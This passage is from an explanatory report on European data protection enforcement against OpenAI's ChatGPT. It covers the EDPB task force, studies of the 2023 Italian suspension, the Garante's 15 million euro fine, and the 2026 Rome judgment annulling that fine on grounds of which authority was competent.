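No single authority had the lead on OpenAI, so the national authorities risked reaching different conclusions. Authorities in Germany, France and Spain opened inquiries after the Italian order. On 13 April 2023 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, set up a task force on ChatGPT to help them share information and coordinate.

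The task force published a report in May 2024, giving only preliminary views because the national investigations were still under way. It left open whether legitimate interest can justify collecting personal data from the web for training. Safeguards such as excluding certain websites and deleting or anonymising personal data before training could help a company's case. Sensitive information can be publicly accessible without the person concerned having chosen to make it public. A company also cannot shift its own responsibility to users through terms that make them responsible for what they type.

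The task force was stricter on accuracy than the Garante had been in April 2023. It concluded that warning users that answers may be wrong is useful but does not satisfy the accuracy principle, and that a company cannot excuse a breach of the GDPR by claiming that compliance is technically impossible. This casts doubt on OpenAI's response to condition 3, which consisted largely of a warning and an offer to remove what it could not correct. But the report did not describe a method of correction that would have been good enough.

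### Effects on innovation

ChatGPT returned after four weeks with changes prompted by the Garante's order, which gives some support to Stanzione's claim that the authority does not block innovation. Some of the changes went beyond the order. The Garante had required tools only for people connecting from Italy, but ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reported that OpenAI gave the extra information to people across Europe and in some cases outside it.

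Economists could use the suspension of ChatGPT as a natural experiment because it came without warning and affected only Italy, for reasons unrelated to the country's economy. They could compare changes in Italy with changes elsewhere over the same days.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. They measured how often users published a release, or finished version of a program. About 2.4% of users in the sample did so on a given day. In the first two working days after the block, the Italian figure fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about 50%, relative to the other two countries, and then recovered. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of users'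 activity showed no significant change.

The two economists later replaced this analysis with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain and compared four working days on either side of the block. They found no significant effect on overall output, except that Italian users closed fewer "issues", which are reported bugs and tasks. Less experienced users did better. On the first two working days they were about 10% more likely to produce anything, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, but they admit that ChatGPT may simply have distracted them. They judged experience by the age of a user's GitHub account, a rough measure, and their results describe ChatGPT as it was in spring 2023.

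*Beyond Code* (2025), another study of software developers, puts the immediate fall in Italian productivity at 8.7%. Estimates range from a fall of half to no overall effect, probably in part because each study measures a different kind of output. The estimate of a fall of half is the least reliable, because its authors have withdrawn it in favour of the larger study.

Many people also bypassed the block. Searches for VPNs, services that make a user appear to be in another country, jumped in Italy, as did use of the anonymity network Tor. The data do not show how many of these people were programmers. If many were, the studies understate the effect of losing ChatGPT completely. The order also protected fewer people than it seemed to, because people who bypassed the block went on giving OpenAI their data.

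The study of share prices shows larger losses. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) sorted listed Italian companies by how far ChatGPT could do or improve their staff's tasks, then matched them with companies elsewhere in Europe of similar size and profitability in the same industry. Between 31 March and 28 April the more exposed Italian companies underperformed by around 9%, and small and young ones did worst. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly. Financial analysts based in Italy also issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on this result.

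A 9% loss is hard to explain by four weeks without a chatbot that staff could partly replace or reach by VPN. Investors may have feared something longer, such as years of strict Italian regulation. Bertomeu and colleagues favour this explanation because the losses did not notably reverse in the two months after ChatGPT returned. But some other problem that hit these companies that spring could also explain the lasting losses. They tested one alternative, a general sensitivity to bad news about Italy, using the day in August 2022 when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for the country. Exposed companies did not suffer similarly that day, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule out others.

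Bertomeu concluded from the results that regulators should always weigh costs and benefits before acting. He told Savat (2023), in *A cautionary tale*, that the Garante had acted "without any consultation of affected parties or elected officials". The objection about elected officials is misplaced, because an independent authority should not ask politicians whether to enforce the law against a particular company. His point about costs is better. The GDPR does not let a company break the law because its product is useful, but the Garante could choose whether to stop the processing at once or investigate while it continued, and the harm to users from stopping it is relevant to that choice.

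Studying a four-week interruption can show how quickly people miss a tool and how they cope without it, but not whether companies will invest less in Italy or launch products later in Europe because they expect similar orders. Google's chatbot Bard, for example, did not reach the EU until 13 July 2023. The Italian order may have contributed to that delay, but none of these studies was designed to detect such an effect.

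## The fine on OpenAI and its annulment in 2026

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned to Italy. It sent OpenAI formal charges on 26 January 2024, held a hearing in April and adopted decision no. 755 on 2 November. The decision fined OpenAI 15 million euros and ordered it to run a six-month media campaign. On every charge except one, which concerned the information campaign of May 2023, the Garante judged OpenAI's conduct up to 30 March 2023, the date of Stanzione's emergency order, so later improvements could lower the fine but not undo a breach.

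### The breaches and OpenAI's defence

OpenAI first disputed when the GDPR began to apply to it. Like Luka, it was based outside the EU, so this depended on when it began to offer its service to people there. OpenAI argued that it had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", and that the GDPR applied only once people in the EU had discovered it and begun using it as a service. The Garante replied that an offer depends on what the company does, not on what users discover. OpenAI had put a free, easy-to-use service online for the whole world, and its lawyers were working on the GDPR paperwork by 11 January 2023.

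OpenAI's argument is somewhat persuasive for the first weeks. Under the GDPR, a website does not count as an offer to people in the EU just because they can access it, and ChatGPT's interface was only in English. But by March 2023 OpenAI had paying subscribers in Italy, which is hard to explain if it was not offering them the service.

The Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal basis for training before the launch. The first draft of its impact assessment dated from 24 February 2023, almost three months after the launch. OpenAI had also supplied an undated document weighing its interests against those of the people concerned, and later said it had first drafted it on the same day. OpenAI pointed out that its privacy policy of 14 March 2023 mentioned a legitimate interest in developing its services, but the Garante considered this late and unclear.

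As in Luka's case, the Garante punished OpenAI for failing to settle on a legal basis in time, but did not decide whether legitimate interest was a valid one. It referred that question to the Irish data protection authority. The question was the more important one because OpenAI had said that over 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages.

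The charge on transparency was broader. OpenAI's privacy policy was available only in English, and new users could not read it before entering their details. It contained nothing about training on data from the web. OpenAI told users that it processed their data to improve its services and "conduct research", which gave them little reason to think it would train a language model on their chats.

OpenAI replied that it had published more than 170 posts, papers and notices about its work since 2016, and that a pop-up warned users that its staff might review their conversations. The Garante answered that ordinary people had no reason to look up these papers. It added that OpenAI could not easily claim both to have informed the public through specialist publications and to have been surprised by ChatGPT's popularity.

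This answer is convincing, but the Garante's choice of article is open to question. The Garante cited Article 13, which covers data that a company collects from the person concerned. Article 14 covers data obtained from other sources, and its fifth paragraph makes an exception where informing everyone would take disproportionate effort. OpenAI cited that paragraph in its appeal. The exception would not have helped OpenAI much, because a company that relies on it still has to make the information public.

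The third charge concerned the **data breach** of 20 March 2023. A company has 72 hours to report a breach to the competent authority. OpenAI reported this one to the Irish authority on 23 March, mentioned the 440 people affected in Italy, and assumed that Ireland would inform the other authorities. It explained that it had been about to set up an Irish subsidiary, which it incorporated only the day after the report. The Garante held that OpenAI should have notified every national authority whose residents were affected. It considered the failure minor because few people were involved and OpenAI had fixed the bug quickly.

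OpenAI argued that neither Italian law nor the GDPR requires **age verification** and that it had adopted the Garante's measures voluntarily. It also listed the filters that limited harmful answers for all users. The Garante relied on OpenAI's terms, which required users aged 13 to 17 to have a parent's permission. OpenAI's legal basis for providing the service was its contract with the user, so it had to be able to show that the contract was valid, and without a check it could not know whether a parent had agreed. This argument is stronger because it does not depend on a general duty to verify ages. The Garante dropped a related charge under Article 8, which covers children's consent, because OpenAI did not rely on consent.

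The last breach was OpenAI's failure to carry out the information campaign the Garante had ordered in April 2023. OpenAI said it had misunderstood the order but had acted in good faith, within about five weeks and without a marketing department. The Garante replied that OpenAI had not agreed the campaign's content with the authority, and that a few newspaper items could not reach the general public.

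The Garante made no finding on ChatGPT's false statements about people. It considered that problem still unresolved and sent it to Ireland too.

### The fine and the media campaign

The Garante treated the violations concerning legal basis, transparency and age as a single course of conduct and fined OpenAI 9 million euros for them together. It added 320,000 euros for the unreported data breach and 5.68 million, more than a third of the total fine, for disobeying its order to run a publicity campaign.

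The Garante rated the first group as serious because ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023 and its training could have involved anyone in Italy with information about them on the web. It found OpenAI grossly negligent for launching a worldwide service without minimum safeguards. OpenAI objected that it had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023, had gained nothing from the breaches and had received no complaints from users at the time. The Garante answered that a company must have the resources its activity requires, and that OpenAI had gained a competitive advantage. It counted the later improvements in OpenAI's favour.

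The total fine was about 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 worldwide turnover of some 948 million euros. The legal maximum of 4% would have been about 38 million euros. The law professor Theodore Christakis nevertheless questioned the fine's proportionality in the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). He thought the findings against OpenAI were hard to contest, but compared the fine with the 20 million euros imposed on Clearview AI for mass biometric surveillance.

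The new campaign was to run for six months on radio and television, in newspapers and online. OpenAI had 60 days to submit a plan, and the Garante had to approve the content. The campaign had to explain how ChatGPT works, how OpenAI collects the data of users and non-users for training, and how people can object or have their data erased. According to Christakis, the Garante had never used this power before.

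OpenAI could have settled the case by paying half the fine within 60 days. It went to court instead.

### The one-stop-shop and OpenAI's move to Ireland

Under Article 55 of the GDPR, each national authority acts on its own territory. Article 56 makes an exception, the one-stop-shop, for cross-border cases against companies with a main or single establishment in the EU. The authority in the country of that establishment, called the *lead authority*, takes the decision but has to cooperate with the other authorities concerned.

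The European Data Protection Board's Opinion 8/2019 covers companies that open their first EU establishment during an investigation, a situation the GDPR does not explicitly address. Under the opinion, the pending case passes to the authority of the country where the company has established itself. Steps already taken remain valid, and the new lead authority can use the evidence. Once an authority has adopted a final decision, a move no longer affects its competence. The establishment must be a real and lasting operation, since registering a company on paper is not enough.

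OpenAI incorporated OpenAI Ireland on 24 March 2023, but the Irish authority recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment only on 15 February 2024. That was 20 days after the Garante sent its charges and almost nine months before it adopted its decision.

The Garante reasoned that the opinion applied only to continuing or repeated breaches, so it kept the breaches it considered complete before 15 February 2024. It sent Ireland the questions of accuracy and legitimate interest, which it regarded as continuing.

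The division was not entirely consistent. The Garante held that the breaches on legal basis, transparency and age were complete on 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT launched. But when it assessed how serious they were, it said they had lasted from that day until 30 March 2023.

### The judgment of 18 March 2026

OpenAI asked the court in Rome to annul the fine and the campaign, or at least to reduce the fine. Its appeal automatically suspended the campaign. On 21 March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full 15 million euros, which it did in May.

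The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), annulled the whole decision. OpenAI had put forward ten grounds, and the judge, Damiana Colla, accepted the first, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide. She agreed that the Garante had lawfully opened the proceedings in January 2024, but held that it should have transferred them to Ireland once the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's establishment there.

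Colla acknowledged that the Board's opinion is not binding law but treated it as an authoritative guide. The Garante relied on a passage stating that the questions before the Board "mainly" concerned continuing or repeated breaches. She replied that "mainly" does not mean "only", and that the Board had merely noted that a company is more likely to move during a long breach than a short one. The deciding factor was whether the authority had already adopted a final decision, and in February 2024 the Garante had not.

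She also reasoned, on practical grounds, that if competence depended on whether a breach was complete, a court would have to examine the breach before it knew whether the right authority had acted. Authorities could disagree about whether the breach was complete, and one case could be divided between several of them, as had happened here.

The Garante also argued that the rules in force at the time of a breach should apply. Colla answered that only the facts had changed, not the law, since OpenAI now had an establishment in the EU. She noted that other national authorities had sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland. No exception applied, because the case was not purely Italian, the decision was not an urgent provisional measure, and Ireland had not declined to act.

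One of Colla's supporting arguments is weak. She cited two rulings of Italy's Court of Cassation that linked the Garante's power to the presence of a company or a stable organisation in Italy. OpenAI had neither in January 2024, when, by her own account, the Garante lawfully opened the proceedings.

Colla declared the other nine grounds "absorbed", meaning she did not need to examine them. They included the legal basis, transparency, the data breach, age verification, the campaign and the size of the fine. **The court therefore did not rule on whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT lawfully.** The judgment did not affect the March 2023 emergency order or the April conditions, because OpenAI had not challenged them in this case. Each side had to pay its own costs, partly because the question was new.

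The American law firm Wilson Sonsini announced the result in *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026). The firm published it as a "client highlight", so it gives OpenAI's side. OpenAI won only on the question of which authority could judge it.

### Can a company escape a case by moving?

Christakis and the Italian data protection lawyer Giulio Monga criticised the reasoning in June 2026. In a summary of their article *Establish, Then Escape?*, they argue that the court took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could take it over. A lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI had none in Ireland when it launched ChatGPT. The ruling may therefore leave no authority able to punish what OpenAI did before it was established there.

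They give the example of DeepSeek, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating. If DeepSeek opened a genuine EU establishment and had it recognised a month before one of those authorities imposed a fine, the Rome court's reasoning would invalidate that fine and any others still pending.

Christakis and Monga also say that the court erased the distinction between completed and continuing breaches without examining it. This is a little unfair, since Colla gave several reasons for rejecting the distinction. But she did assume, without argument, that Ireland could punish breaches from before the move. The problem is clearest with the data breach, because OpenAI's deadline for reporting it expired on 23 March 2023, before its Irish subsidiary existed.

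The Board's opinion gives some support to both sides. It says that "any" pending proceeding moves to the new lead authority, which would be pointless if that authority could not decide it. However, it also explains that it focuses on continuing breaches because a breach must last some time for the establishment to change during it. The Board's task force on ChatGPT likewise mentioned only continuing breaches when it noted in 2024 that pending cases should move.

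The argument for the court's solution is that it provides legal certainty. A company and the authorities can check the date of a final decision much more easily than they can agree on when a breach ended, as the Garante's inconsistency shows. The Garante's approach would also have let Italy fine OpenAI for naming its legal basis too late while Ireland decided whether that basis was valid, whereas a single authority could consider both questions together.

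The court's rule makes it clear which authority is competent, but it works well only if the Irish authority can punish earlier conduct. OpenAI would be in an awkward position if it denied this in Dublin, because it argued in Rome that only the Irish authority could decide the case. That argument would not, however, give the Irish authority a power it lacks in law.

It is also doubtful that OpenAI moved to escape the Italian case. It incorporated the Irish company six days before Stanzione's order and said it had begun the work before the data breach. By September 2023 it was recruiting a privacy manager, a lawyer and other staff in Dublin, according to Fortune's *OpenAI realizes that engaging with Europe, rather than threatening it* (2023). The magazine thought the reason was obvious, since OpenAI faced privacy cases all over the EU without a European headquarters. Setting up in Ireland for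 that reason is a legitimate use of the one-stop-shop, but the judgment gives other companies a reason to establish a European headquarters quickly.

Earlier orders against a company that moves stay valid under the Board's opinion, and other national authorities can still take urgent provisional measures under Article 66. But the company could avoid a fine from an authority that has already done most of the work on the case. The Garante could have reduced this risk by acting sooner, since it took almost ten months after order no. 112 to bring its charges.

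### The appeal and the Irish authority

The Garante received the judgment on 19 March 2026 and said it could not decide on an appeal before seeing the full reasoning, which became public on 28 May. In June PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reported that an appeal was still possible. No appeal was publicly known in late 2026, though the Garante may have filed one.

An appeal would go straight to the Court of Cassation because the ordinary courts decide such cases at a single level, as a ruling in another Garante case shows (Corte di cassazione, 2026). Christakis and Monga want the EU's Court of Justice to settle whether a lead authority can punish conduct from before the company's move. As a court of last instance, the Court of Cassation would normally have to refer the question to the Court of Justice if it considered EU law unclear.

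The Irish authority now has the Garante's file on accuracy and legitimate interest, as well as files from other countries. By March 2026, no authority except the Garante had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period, according to Christakis. It is not publicly clear what the Irish authority has done with the files.

Critics of Ireland's data protection authority expect little from it. The privacy organisation noyb says that only 0.6% of the fines Ireland has announced against large companies have been collected, PPC Land reports. The figure is low partly because companies have appealed, so it does not prove that the authority is unwilling to act. The authority has sometimes been effective on AI without issuing fines. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause AI training on public posts by adults in the EU, and Meta resumed almost a year later with better notices and an easier way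 to object. In August 2024 it took X to court over training the chatbot Grok on users' posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. Both cases concerned what companies were doing at the time, so they do not show whether Ireland would or could punish OpenAI for its conduct in 2022 and 2023.

### Was it Europe's only fine on generative AI?

Christakis and Monga describe the OpenAI fine as the only one "ever imposed on a generative-AI launch". PPC Land makes the broader claim that it is the only final sanction against a major AI provider. The Garante also fined Luka in April 2025 and Character.AI's maker in July 2026, both over generative AI services. PPC Land's claim holds only if Luka does not count as a major provider.

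The narrower claim is correct if "launch" means the launch of ChatGPT. It is less accurate about the period, because the Garante judged Luka's conduct as of February 2023, when ChatGPT had been available for barely two months.

The Rome judgment could also matter for Luka's pending appeal. If another court follows the same reasoning, Luka would only have to prove that its alleged Dutch office was a genuine establishment when the Garante fined the company in April 2025, even if the office did not exist when the Garante ordered it to stop in February 2023.
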